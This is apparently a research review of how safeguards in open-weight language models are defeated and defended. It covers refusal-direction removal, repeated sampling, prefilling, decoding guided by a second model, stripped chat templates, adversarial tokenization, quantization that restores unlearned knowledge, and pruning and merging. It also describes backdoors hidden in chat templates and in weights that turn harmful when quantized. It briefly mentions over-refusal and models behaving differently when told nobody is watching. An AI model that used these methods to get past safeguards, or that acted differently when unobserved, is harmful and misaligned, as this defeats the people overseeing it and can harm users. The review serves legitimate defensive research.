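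The most extensive comparison so far comes from Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, who ran seven defences against five attacks on eight models. Their own defence trains the model to reduce

d = (difference between the two means along r)² / (sum of the two variances along r)

When d is small, harmful and harmless prompts overlap along r, and the attacker's estimate carries little information. Additional training terms keep the model refusing harmful requests, including after a compliant prefill. The table gives average harm scores, from 0 to 1, for Qwen2.5-7B. Heretic is a public tool that automatically searches for an effective abliteration.

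| Defence | Difference of means removed | Heretic | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

ReFAT gave almost no protection here, and both ReFAT and ART made prefilling work better than it did on the undefended model. Brugere and colleagues retrained each defence at its published default settings, on a model that Yu and colleagues had not used, and let the attacker choose the best layer. A defence that needs careful tuning for each model would look worse in this test. Even so, the gap between 10% in one paper and 0.73 in another resembles what happened when other people tested RepNoise and TAR, and INSEP's good results come from its own developers.

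They also found that some defences scored well only because the model had stopped being useful. The LAT version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama had a harm score of 0.003, but it refused 86% of harmless requests.

INSEP also has limits. The attackers in these tests mostly estimated the direction from prompts that overlap with those used to train the defence, and none optimised a new direction against the defended model. Brugere and colleagues exclude harmful fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat, and Muhamed and colleagues assume an attacker who does no fine-tuning. SEAM and TAR make the opposite assumption, that the attacker fine-tunes the model but does not edit its activations.

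Attackers are also moving away from estimating directions. A newer method, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, adjusts each chosen weight matrix until the outputs for harmful prompts resemble those for harmless ones. Young compared it with direction-based methods on five pairs of older and newer models, using 972 harmful prompts. After direction-based removal, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point below their predecessors' to 37 points above. After Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, they ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above. The comparison is preliminary because the Arbitrary-Rank Ablation results come from a single run per model. Still, Young expects defences that disrupt the estimate of a direction to become less useful if attackers stop relying on one.

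## Do decoding rules, chat templates and tokenizers belong to the threat surface?

Decoding rules, chat templates and tokenizers belong to an open-weight model's threat surface because the person running the model controls all three, and researchers have obtained harmful answers by changing each of them. These changes don't alter the weights or require an activation hook, so most of the defences described so far don't address them. The evidence is strongest for decoding, mixed for chat templates, and thin for tokenizers. One striking result for chat templates is probably due to a flaw in a test rather than an attack.

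### Repeated sampling

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request in 2% of its sampled answers. Someone who draws 100 answers gets at least one compliant answer with probability

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A user who samples ten answers has an 18% chance of getting at least one that isn't a refusal, and with 35 answers the odds are slightly better than even. A tester who takes one greedy answer per prompt, where the model always chooses its most likely next token, will probably see only refusals, because a refusal is by far the most likely opening. The tester will then record a 0% success rate, even though a user who keeps sampling can get past the refusals seven times in eight.

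The calculation assumes that every request has the same 2% chance. The average would also be 2% if the model always answered one request in 50 and never answered the others, but then 100 tries per request would still get answers to only 2% of requests. If half the requests have a 4% chance and the rest have none, 100 tries per request get answers to about 49%. Testers therefore can't use an average to work out the effect of repeated sampling, and have to sample each prompt many times.

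As a baseline for their study of prefilling, Struppek and colleagues sent each of 179 harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, 115 times with no prefill. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. If every answer were equally likely to be harmful, a 1.5% chance per answer would be enough to produce that figure. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused most consistently.

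*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example of what a greedy test misses. The greedy answer to one prompt was safe, but several of 16 sampled answers were harmful. This single case was chosen as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how common the problem is. The paper also compares how the model behaves when told that someone is watching and when told that nobody will ever audit its answers. The difference was often much larger among sampled answers than among greedy ones.

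Raising the temperature makes unlikely openings more likely. Suppose a model has only two possible opening tokens, and the odds are 49 to 1 in favour of refusing over complying at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the odds fall to √49 to 1, or 7 to 1. The chance of a compliant opening rises from 2% to 12.5%, and ten samples would produce at least one 74% of the time. With a full vocabulary the gain is less certain, because a high temperature also makes thousands of irrelevant tokens more likely. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more samples and more randomness each significantly raise the success rate of jailbreaks. But very high temperatures can make answers incoherent, and repeated sampling alone mostly returns the same refusal in different words.

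In the best-known decoding attack, Huang and colleagues (2023) varied the temperature and the two truncation settings, top-k and nucleus sampling, and looked for any harmful answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) ran the attack on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. It succeeded on 54.9% of one set of harmful requests and on 84.3% of the set that Huang and colleagues had used.

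*Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) qualifies these figures in two ways. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the best temperature gave a success rate of 80.3%, but a model that scored the answers for harmfulness gave them an average of only 1.84, compared with 0.77 for no attack and 3.90 for Zhao and colleagues' own, stronger attack. Many of the counted successes therefore probably offered little help. Zhao and colleagues also note that Huang and colleagues reported no success when Llama 2's system prompt stayed in place, so the high success rates reflect both the changed sampling settings and the missing system prompt.

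### Why the first few tokens matter

Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that sampling attacks and prefilling both work because refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with one of two stock phrases. When the researchers wrote the start of a refusal for the base model, which has no safety training, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. In ordinary text, people who begin by refusing seldom go on to comply, and the base model had learned that pattern in pretraining. Developers could therefore make a model look safe by training little more than its opening words.

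To see whether real chat models work this way, they compared a chat model with its base version at each position in a set of harmful answers. Both models received the request and the answer up to that point, and the difference between their next-token probabilities was

D = Σ p_chat(i) · log( p_chat(i) / p_base(i) )

where the sum runs over all tokens i. D, known as the KL divergence, is zero when the two models agree. In both the Llama and Gemma models it was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

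The probability of a whole harmful answer is a product:

P(answer | request) = P(first token | request) × P(rest | request, first token)

Training can bring the probability of a compliant answer close to zero by making a compliant first token unlikely, even if the model would almost always continue to comply after one. A person who samples repeatedly will sometimes get a compliant first token by chance, and prefilling guarantees one.

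Ordinary training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts to comply and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, developers score the model's own answers. If the model almost always opens with a refusal, they almost never see what it would write after a compliant opening, so they can rarely penalise it.

When Qi, Panda and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama 2 chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, up from nearly zero. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%. The same weakness may explain why fine-tuning can remove refusals with so little training. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were in the first few tokens of the model's answers.

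"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" also tests a way to extend safety training past the first few tokens of a reply. The model was fine-tuned on 256 harmful requests, and half the time up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer came before the refusal, to teach it to stop partway through. Prefilling then succeeded at most 4.5% of the time. The sampling attack's success rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on one set of requests and from 84.3% to 1.0% on the other. The model's win rate in a standard comparison of ordinary answers fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still break the safety training, though often less completely than before.

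The prefills in that test were much like those in the training data, since both were plain openings of harmful answers. Struppek and colleagues found that success depends heavily on the choice of prefill. They tried 23 strategies, each in five versions, and counted a strategy as successful on a request if any version worked. Averaged over six recent large models, a generic phrase of agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests, a phrase that also named the topic on 47.1%, and the best strategy, which imitated an internal system message, on 73.7%. This variation may explain why Kuo and colleagues' single fixed phrase added so little against SEAM and TAR.

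An attacker who could use all 23 prefilling strategies succeeded on close to 100% of requests for nearly every model, and on 75% for the thinking version of Qwen3-Next. The baseline without prefilling allowed the same 115 attempts per request, so the number of attempts can't explain the difference. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and several other models that reason before they answer often wrote the harmful content in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. A tester who scored only the final answer would record a refusal, although the person running the model can read the reasoning too. gpt-oss-120b was more resistant, and prefilling its reasoning worked on only 25% of requests. When Struppek and colleagues left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer, they succeeded on at least 99%, but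 the model's score on a set of mathematics problems fell by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the strategy. When they wrote the model's usual safety check for it, with a verdict that the request was safe, they succeeded on 92.2% of requests and the mathematics score fell by only 4.8 points.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as concentrated in the first few tokens. It proposes keeping the training near the start of the answer but replacing the stock refusal with an explicit assessment of the request and a decision. That could stop a simple phrase of agreement from working, but a person who controls the output can write the assessment and the decision too, as Struppek and colleagues did with gpt-oss.

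Prefilling a model also doesn't always produce answers as good as abliterating it does. Struppek and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to compare successful prefilled answers with answers from abliterated copies of the same models, judging clarity, completeness and depth. The prefilled answer won 86.9% of comparisons for gpt-oss-120b, but the abliterated copy's answer won 92.2% for the thinking version of Qwen3-Next. They call this comparison preliminary, and they did not check whether the answers were correct.

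### Guidance from a second model

Instead of choosing the opening words, an attacker can have a smaller model steer the larger one. Zhao and colleagues used two small models for this, an ordinary safe one and a copy fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. At each token, the software multiplies the large model's probabilities by the ratio between the two small models' probabilities:

p(i) ∝ p_large(i) × ( p_unsafe(i) / p_safe(i) )^α

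The exponent α sets how strongly the small models steer the large model. Suppose the large model gives a refusing first token a probability of 98% and a compliant one 2%. The safe small model gives them 95% and 5%, and the unsafe one gives them 5% and 95%. With α = 1, the refusing token gets a weight of 0.98 × 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.05, and the compliant token gets 0.02 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.38. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, the compliant token has a probability of 88%.

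Later in the answer, the two small models' predictions become more similar, so the ratio moves towards 1 and the large model increasingly determines the text. This is why the method can produce better answers than the small unsafe model could alone. With α = 1.5, two 7-billion-parameter models raised the attack success rate against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on AdvBench from 0.2% to 99.2%. The average harmfulness score was 3.90, compared with 3.36 for the small unsafe model. Running the two small models added about 20% to the computation for each answer. A pair with only 1.3 billion parameters each reached a 74.0% success rate.

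The attacker has to obtain an unsafe small model, and the models normally have to share a vocabulary. When Zhao and colleagues used the Llama 2 base model instead of a fine-tuned one, the success rate was only 35.7%. Their results for other model families are less informative, because some of those models already complied with most requests. InternLM's 20-billion-parameter model answered 92.1% of requests with no attack.

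A defence against fine-tuning the large model does not block this route, because the attacker fine-tunes the small one. A developer who releases a family of models in several sizes would have to protect all of them, and an attacker could still look for another small model with the same vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues did not test any defence designed to resist fine-tuning, so how well TAR or SEAM would work is unknown. They did try a short round of training that lowers the probability of harmful answers, which cut the success of sampling attacks by 20 to 40 percentage points but the success of their own attack by only 5 to 10.

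### TAR and the chat template

The usual test on WMDP-Bio gives the model a question as plain text, with no chat template, and compares the scores of the letters A to D as the next token. On that test, TAR-Bio-v1, the first public release of TAR's biology model, scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. When Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR, they put the same questions into Llama 3's chat template. The model then tended to write out its answer instead of starting with a letter, so they had GPT-4o and human readers identify which option each answer matched. The model was right more than 45% of the time, whether GPT-4o or the human readers did the scoring.

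They had changed both the prompt and the scoring, but another of their experiments helps separate their effects. All the figures below use the original scoring by letter. The start marker is a special token that the software can place at the start of a text.

| Prompt | Undefended Llama 3 | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| With start marker | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
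| With chat template | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| With both | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

Adding one token raised the first release's score by about 16 points with the question and scoring unchanged. The model had kept much of the knowledge, but the prompt format affected whether its answers showed it. Scoring by letter also misses knowledge. Even the undefended model appears to lose 21 points when both the template and the marker are present, most likely because it writes sentences where the test expects a letter. With both present, switching from letters to written answers raised the first release's score from 35.4% to above 45%.

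This is better described as poor measurement than as tampering. The test left out the chat template, which is the format Llama 3's developer intended people to use and which standard chat software applies automatically. TAR's developers followed the benchmark's standard procedure, so they deserve little blame for the choice, but their low score applied only to a format that few users would ever see.

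They later found that many biology texts had been mistakenly included in the data meant to preserve harmless knowledge, removed them, and released TAR-Bio-v2. The new version stays near 25% in all four formats, but it also does badly on harmless biology. When Qi and colleagues asked it 100 basic questions, such as what microbiology is, it often produced strings of unrelated words. They call this exaggerated safety behaviour, although the examples they print are nonsense rather than refusals. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a language model. Average perplexity was 3.8 for the original Llama 3, 5.0 for the first release and 16.4 for the second. A model that can't answer basic biology questions would do badly on WMDP-Bio whether or not it had lost dangerous knowledge, so the second release's low scores are weaker evidence of selective unlearning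 than they appear.

The second release is still sensitive to format on other tasks. Adding the start marker cut its score on a test of truthful answers from 31.6% to 6.8%.

### Removing or rewriting the template

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, made the opposite change by removing the markers that show who is speaking and sending the harmful request as bare text. Llama 3 8B went from answering none of the requests to answering 50.0%, according to a safety classifier. Llama 2 went from 0% to 12.7%, and Mistral 7B from 22.9% to 55.6%.

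Replacing the markers had much less effect than removing them. With templates borrowed from other models, neither Llama model answered more than 3.3% of requests, and Mistral answered fewer than with its own template. So the safety training carried over fairly well to unfamiliar markers. With no markers, the model may continue the request as if it were a document instead of answering it, as a base model does. Training on examples of the attack reduced the problem but made the model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks.

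Unlike the change to TAR's prompt, removing the markers takes the model out of its intended format in order to weaken a safeguard. It counts as a modification here even though the weights are unchanged. A rule that treated all template changes as attacks, or none of them, would misclassify one of these two cases.

An attacker can also use a chat template to harm the person who downloads the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* describes an attacker who edits the template in a model file and re-uploads it. The edited template adds a hidden instruction only when a chosen phrase appears in the user's message. Across 18 models, the phrase cut accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average, and the models showed no measurable loss without it. Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the files.

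The danger comes partly from how people share models. Developers usually release full-precision weights, and volunteers repackage them, along with a chat template, into smaller files that run on ordinary computers. As of April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million files in the most common format for such repackaging, containing 3,130 distinct templates. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that uses the template stored with the tokenizer to insert an instruction after the system prompt.

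A claim that a downloaded copy is safe for an honest user has to cover the template as well as the weights, because a check of the weights alone would miss these template attacks. The attacks don't test whether a model resists misuse by its owner, who could type the instruction directly.

### Splitting the same words differently

A tokenizer normally splits a given text in only one way, but its vocabulary allows many others. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" are also in its vocabulary. The word has six gaps between letters, so there are up to 2⁶ = 64 ways to split it, depending on which pieces the vocabulary contains, and far more ways to split a whole sentence.

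Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, asked whether splitting a harmful request into tokens in an unusual way could get it past a model's refusals without changing a letter. They first checked whether models still understood text split this way. In a test of just 15 questions, accuracy fell gradually as the splits moved further from the usual one, so moderately unusual splits kept most of the meaning. They suggest that pretraining uses enough text to give a model some grasp of many splits, while safety training uses far less and covers only the usual one.

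The attack starts from one split and repeatedly makes the small change that most increases the probability of a compliant opening. It needs the model's token probabilities but no training. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores (from 0 to 1) on AdvBench. The last column gives the best score among three other attacks, which change the prompt's text.

| Model | Usual split | Adversarial split | Best text-based attack |
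|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.023 | 0.275 | 0.073 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.020 | 0.150 | 0.429 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.015 | 0.214 | 0.447 |

The effect is real but moderate, and on two of the three models an ordinary jailbreak worked better. Combining methods sometimes helped a great deal. On OLMo 2, adding unusual splits to one text-based attack raised its score from 0.239 to 0.670. The models had only 1 to 7 billion parameters, and there is little evidence on whether larger or newer ones share the weakness.

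A company that hosts a model can mostly prevent this by accepting only text and tokenizing it itself. It could also convert any tokens it receives back into text and retokenize that, but this is not a complete fix when different tokens stand for the same text, as 8,381 pairs do in Gemma 2. Someone running the model on their own hardware can skip both steps.

There is even less evidence on other tokenizer changes. For special tokens, the closest results are the ones above, where Jiang and colleagues removed the markers and Qi and colleagues added one. Those studies changed which special tokens appeared in the prompt but did not test changes to what the tokens mean to the model, such as reassigning a marker to another entry in the vocabulary.

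None of these studies replaced a model's whole vocabulary to see whether its refusals survived. This attack would probably be unattractive, because a model with a new vocabulary and its old embeddings would receive nonsense. Making it work again would normally take new embeddings and further training, both of which change the weights. A claim about fine-tuning should cover that training, but a test that always uses the original tokenizer would not show whether it does.

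### Are these just ordinary jailbreaks?

A sceptic could say that most of this has little to do with open weights. Customers of hosted models can also send a request a hundred times, and Jiang and colleagues ran several of their attacks on closed models. A prefilled opening produced harmful answers to 91.0% of requests on Google's Gemini Pro and 48.1% on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, both from before mid-2024. If an attack also works on closed models, it seems odd to count its success as a failure to resist tampering.

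But hosts decide which of these changes to allow, and they don't all allow the same ones.

| Change | Can a customer of a hosted model make it? |
|---|---|
| Draw many answers | Yes, within the host's limits |
| Prefill the answer | On some services |
| Remove the template's markers | On GPT-3.5 in 2024, but not on Gemini or Claude |
| Guide decoding with a second model | Only if the host reveals enough token scores |
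| Split words in unusual ways | Only if the host accepts tokens as well as text |

A host can withdraw any of these options the day after somebody publishes an attack, but the developer of an open-weight model can't. *Strategic Deflection* (2025) also describes direct access to token scores as a way for attackers of open models to go beyond prompts.

Even repeated sampling, which needs no special access, is much less useful against a host. If the host's filter independently blocks 95% of harmful answers from the model that complies 2% of the time, the chance of getting a harmful answer falls to 0.1% per try, and the chance of getting at least one in 100 tries falls from 87% to about 10%. The host would also block about two answers in those 100 tries, which might lead it to look at the account. A person running the same model alone faces no filter, and nobody else sees the failed attempts.

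Kuo and colleagues point out that that person can also combine changes freely by editing the weights, prefilling the answer and sampling many times. Combinations don't always help. Adding a prefill to abliteration lowered the success rate against SEAM on AdvBench from 96% to 88%, but an attacker can try abliteration with and without the prefill and keep whichever works better.

The threat surface consists of whatever the attacker can change, so it includes decoding rules, chat templates and tokenizers. A refusal that holds only under greedy decoding, with the standard template and the usual tokenizer, depends on three settings that the attacker chooses. A developer can still reasonably reserve the word "tampering" for changes to the model itself, and the sceptic is right that testing with a prompt alone reveals little about open weights in particular.

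## Can quantization, pruning or merging undo a safeguard?

Quantization, pruning and merging can each undo a safeguard, but none does so reliably. Quantization that rounds a model's weights to 4 bits has brought back text that researchers had trained the model to forget. It has also made some chat models refuse less and others refuse more. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes all three as ordinary ways to customise an open-weight model, and notes that they need no new data. Most people who use them want a smaller or more capable model and aren't thinking about its safeguards.

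### How rounding can reverse unlearning

Rounding weights to a coarse grid can erase small fine-tuning updates, including those that unlearning usually makes. Suppose the grid has a step of 0.01, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.123 to 0.118. Both values round to 0.12, so the quantized weight is the same with or without unlearning. If this happens at most weights, rounding erases most of the unlearning.

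The size of the step depends on the number of bits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, explain the effect with this scheme:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Δ is the step, N is the number of bits, and max|w| is the largest weight in the block. If the largest weight is 0.16, the step at 4 bits is 0.02, and 0.123 and 0.118 still both round to 0.12. At 8 bits the step is 0.00125 and the two weights round to 0.1225 and 0.1175, so the change survives.

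Zhang and colleagues tested this on models that had learned either a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. They used two basic unlearning methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly, and negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the text less likely than it was under the original model. They ran each method alone and with each of two penalties for forgetting other things, which gave six versions. The four with a penalty kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Quantizing to 8 bits changed little. GPTQ and AWQ, which use sample text to reduce rounding errors, gave nearly the same 4-bit results as plain rounding.

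Quantization can expose knowledge that unlearning left in a model. In one test on Harry Potter, the original model scored 99.8 for reproducing the books word for word. Unlearning by gradient ascent with a penalty cut the score to 13.0, but 4-bit quantization raised it to 75.6, which is 89% of the original model's 4-bit score of 85.3. A model trained without the books scored 14.3 at full precision and 13.6 at 4 bits, so quantization doesn't create the knowledge.

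Zhang and colleagues write that a change has to exceed the step to survive rounding, which is too strong. With a step of 0.01, a weight that moves from 0.126 to 0.121 goes from 0.13 to 0.12 after rounding. If the weights lie evenly between grid points, a change δ smaller than Δ crosses a boundary with probability δ/Δ, and then becomes a full step:

average change after rounding = (δ/Δ) × Δ = δ

Rounding preserves the update on average, but it moves a few weights by large amounts and leaves many unchanged. Since rounding reverses the forgetting, the forgetting must also be sensitive to this kind of disturbance.

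Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, give a reason why it would be. If quantization adds an error ε to the weights W, the unlearning loss changes by approximately

gᵀε + ½ εᵀHε

where g is the slope of the loss at W and H is its curvature. They found that the loss curved much more sharply for the forgotten text than for the retained text. Forgetting held only in a narrow region around the unlearned weights, and rounding pushed the model out of it.

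### Unlearning that survives rounding

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, SURE, that makes larger updates but only to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted text. Wang and colleagues round the most sensitive weights during unlearning, much as a later quantizer would, and update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. The table shows results on the news articles for gradient ascent with one of the penalties. The first two scores should be low and the last should be high.

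| Model | Word-for-word recall | Forgotten knowledge | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 4-bit | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Trained without the articles, 4-bit | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Unlearned, full precision | 14.1 | 27.1 | 23.1 |
| Unlearned, 4-bit | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| Unlearned with SURE, 4-bit | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Unlearned with Wang and colleagues' method, 4-bit | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |

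Plain quantization also restored knowledge that unlearning was meant to keep but had damaged, which suggests that it undid the whole update. Both remedies reduce the knowledge meant to be forgotten to about the level of a model that never saw the articles, but they also weaken some of the knowledge that should stay. The damage can be much worse, as when SURE, used with another version of gradient ascent on the Harry Potter books, cut the model's score on a test of truthful answers from 35.1% to 0.2%.

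*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) puts the unlearning into a LoRA adapter, so that the changes are concentrated and large enough to survive quantization. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls quantization "one of the easiest attacks on unlearning", because it takes no special prompts and no further training. With its own method, word-for-word recall of the news articles was only 5.8 at 4 bits, but the score for knowledge the model was meant to forget rose by 9.4 points to 28.8.

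All these tests concern copyrighted text, and the result may not hold for hazardous knowledge. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found the same reversal for NPO on Harry Potter, where the forgotten-knowledge score rose from 2.1 to 30.3 at 4 bits. But on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, accuracy was 28% at every precision after NPO and fell from 27% to 26% after RMU.

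The lack of recovery at 4 bits is reassuring for RMU, which kept an MMLU score of 56% at that precision. It means less for NPO, because rounding can't reveal much in a model that has lost the ability to answer. NPO left the model with a score of 46%, and in one printed example the model answered an open question with a repeated string of nonsense. A repetition on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also found no recovery at 4 bits, but both experiments relied on multiple-choice questions.

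### What ordinary quantization does to refusal

Studies disagree even about whether quantization increases or decreases refusal. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format across six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Seven of the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ refused 12 to 68 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the original, while a standard measure of answer quality held steady or improved. But in Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format for ordinary computers, refusal rates changed by less than 3 points in all six models, as scored by a judge model.

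In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) asked whether any change as large as the rounding errors would weaken refusal, or whether the particular errors matter. If W is the original model and E the rounding error, the quantized model is W + E. Kaya compared it with W − E, which has the same errors with their signs reversed, and with six models whose errors were either shuffled or replaced by random noise of the same size. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of harmful requests each model fulfilled.

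| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, prefilled answers | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rounding errors | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Errors with signs reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled or random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The results with reversed signs were not statistically significant on their own, but each differed clearly from the result with the actual errors, so the direction of the shift seems to depend on the specific errors and not just their size. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift in either setting.

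The quantized Llama model also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. When Kaya applied only half the rounding error, the model already complied 5.8 points less often, although its predictions on ordinary text had barely changed. A developer who checks only general quality could miss this shift.

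Two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently if the specific errors introduced by quantization matter. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had a refusal rate 23 percentage points lower than the original's, while Kaya's showed no clear change. Both results may be right, because Kadadekar and Kaya used different software, and Kadadekar asked for harmful help directly while Kaya used jailbreak prompts. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) compared 66 quantized copies and, according to Kaya, found that no method was consistently the safest.

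Changes in individual answers are a poor guide to whether quantization has weakened a safeguard. With Kaya's 8-bit copies, the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts with prefilled answers, but the overall compliance rate did not change significantly. A tester who counted only the refusals that turned into compliance would report damage and miss a similar number of changes in the other direction.

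Some quantization methods also train the model, and the choice of training data can then affect safety more than the rounding does. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, applied one of these methods, AQLM, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The original model answered 0.3% of harmful requests. The 4-bit copy answered 18.5% when the method used ten harmless examples and 77.4% when it used ten harmful ones. At 8 bits the figures were 17.1% and 75.3%. Because the 4-bit and 8-bit results were so similar, the fine-tuning probably caused most of the increase, and using AQLM with harmful examples is effectively a fine-tuning attack.

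Chen and colleagues also report that an attack at a raised temperature succeeded 42.4% of the time against a 4-bit AWQ copy, which was made without any training. The same attack succeeded 29.8% of the time against the original, so quantization added about 13 percentage points.

Software can also round the KV cache, the activations it stores from earlier tokens. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examines which previously refused prompts a model complies with when its cache is rounded. A definition of tampering limited to weights would exclude this rounding, although users may do it for the same reason they quantize weights, to save memory.

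### Models built to turn harmful when quantized

An attacker can use rounding to hide a harmful model inside one that looks safe. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned a model to misbehave. For each weight, they then worked out the range of values that would round to the same number. With a step of 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.118 can move anywhere between 0.115 and 0.125 and still round to 0.12. Finally, they trained the misbehaviour away while keeping every weight within its range. The published model behaves well, but quantizing it restores the misbehaviour.

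In one test, a 3-billion-parameter coding model wrote secure code 70.5% of the time before the attack. At full precision, the attacked version did so 82.6% of the time, so a user comparing the two would have preferred it. At 8 bits, the attacked version wrote secure code only 2.8% of the time. Eight-bit rounding left unlearning almost intact, but it gave no protection here because the attackers had fitted the ranges to that format.

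Q4_K_M is harder to attack because it chooses the grid for each block of weights by an optimisation over all the weights in the block, so nobody can calculate the exact ranges. It belongs to GGUF, the family of formats in which volunteers share most small copies of models. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, got around this by estimating a narrower range from the distance between each weight and its rounded value. Their attacked version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had a jailbreak rate of 4.3% at full precision, compared with 20.0% for the original, but 92.0% in Q4_K_M, with almost no loss on MMLU. Q4_K_M hardly affected refusal in Kadadekar's and Kaya's tests, so a format's good record with ordinary models is little evidence of how it will affect a model that someone has designed to fail when quantized.

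Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them can break the attack, because it moves weights out of the ranges the attacker relied on. In the coding test, the noise restored the original model's level of security. The right amount of noise differs from model to model, and too much damages general ability.

*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker publishes only a LoRA adapter. It works even if the victim uses a trusted base model and a trusted quantizer, and the attacker doesn't need to know which quantization format the victim will choose. Checking the base model's files would not reveal it.

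### Pruning and low-rank edits

People usually prune a model to make it smaller or faster, and the effect on a safeguard depends on which weights they remove. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) searched for weights that matter for refusal but matter little for ordinary ability. Removing these weights, about 3% of the parameters, weakened the models' refusals while leaving most of their usefulness intact. Low-rank edits, which remove a few directions from a weight matrix, had a similar effect.

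Someone who prunes a model to save memory normally keeps the weights that matter most for general text, and might remove some safety-related ones by accident. In March 2026 Casper and colleagues wrote that nobody had studied pruning, low-rank edits, merging or quantization as attacks on tamper-resistant training. Kuo and colleagues have since tested one low-rank edit, abliteration, against two such training methods, TAR and SEAM.

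### Merging

People often merge related models by averaging their weights. Let b be the weights of a base model, s the change made by safety training, and t₁ and t₂ the further changes that turn the safe model into two specialised ones. Their average is

½(b + s + t₁) + ½(b + s + t₂) = b + s + ½(t₁ + t₂)

The merge keeps all of s, so merging two safe related models will often produce a safe model. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged every pair of five specialised models, and the ten merged models answered almost none of the plain harmful requests.

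Merging a chat model with its own base model shrinks s, because the base contains none of it. If the chat model has a share λ of the average, the result is b + λs, and at λ = 0 the safety training is gone. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the arithmetic used to add safety to a model can also subtract it. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested a range of such averages with Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. Scores on a test of toxic text fell towards the base model's level. WMDP scores stayed roughly flat, at 60% to 62% for Qwen, because refusal training had left the hazardous knowledge in place and there was little for the merge to restore.

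That paper argues that these merges add no new risk if the base model is already public, because the base sets a "Safety Floor". But a merged model could follow instructions better than the base and refuse less than the chat model, which might make it more useful to an attacker than either.

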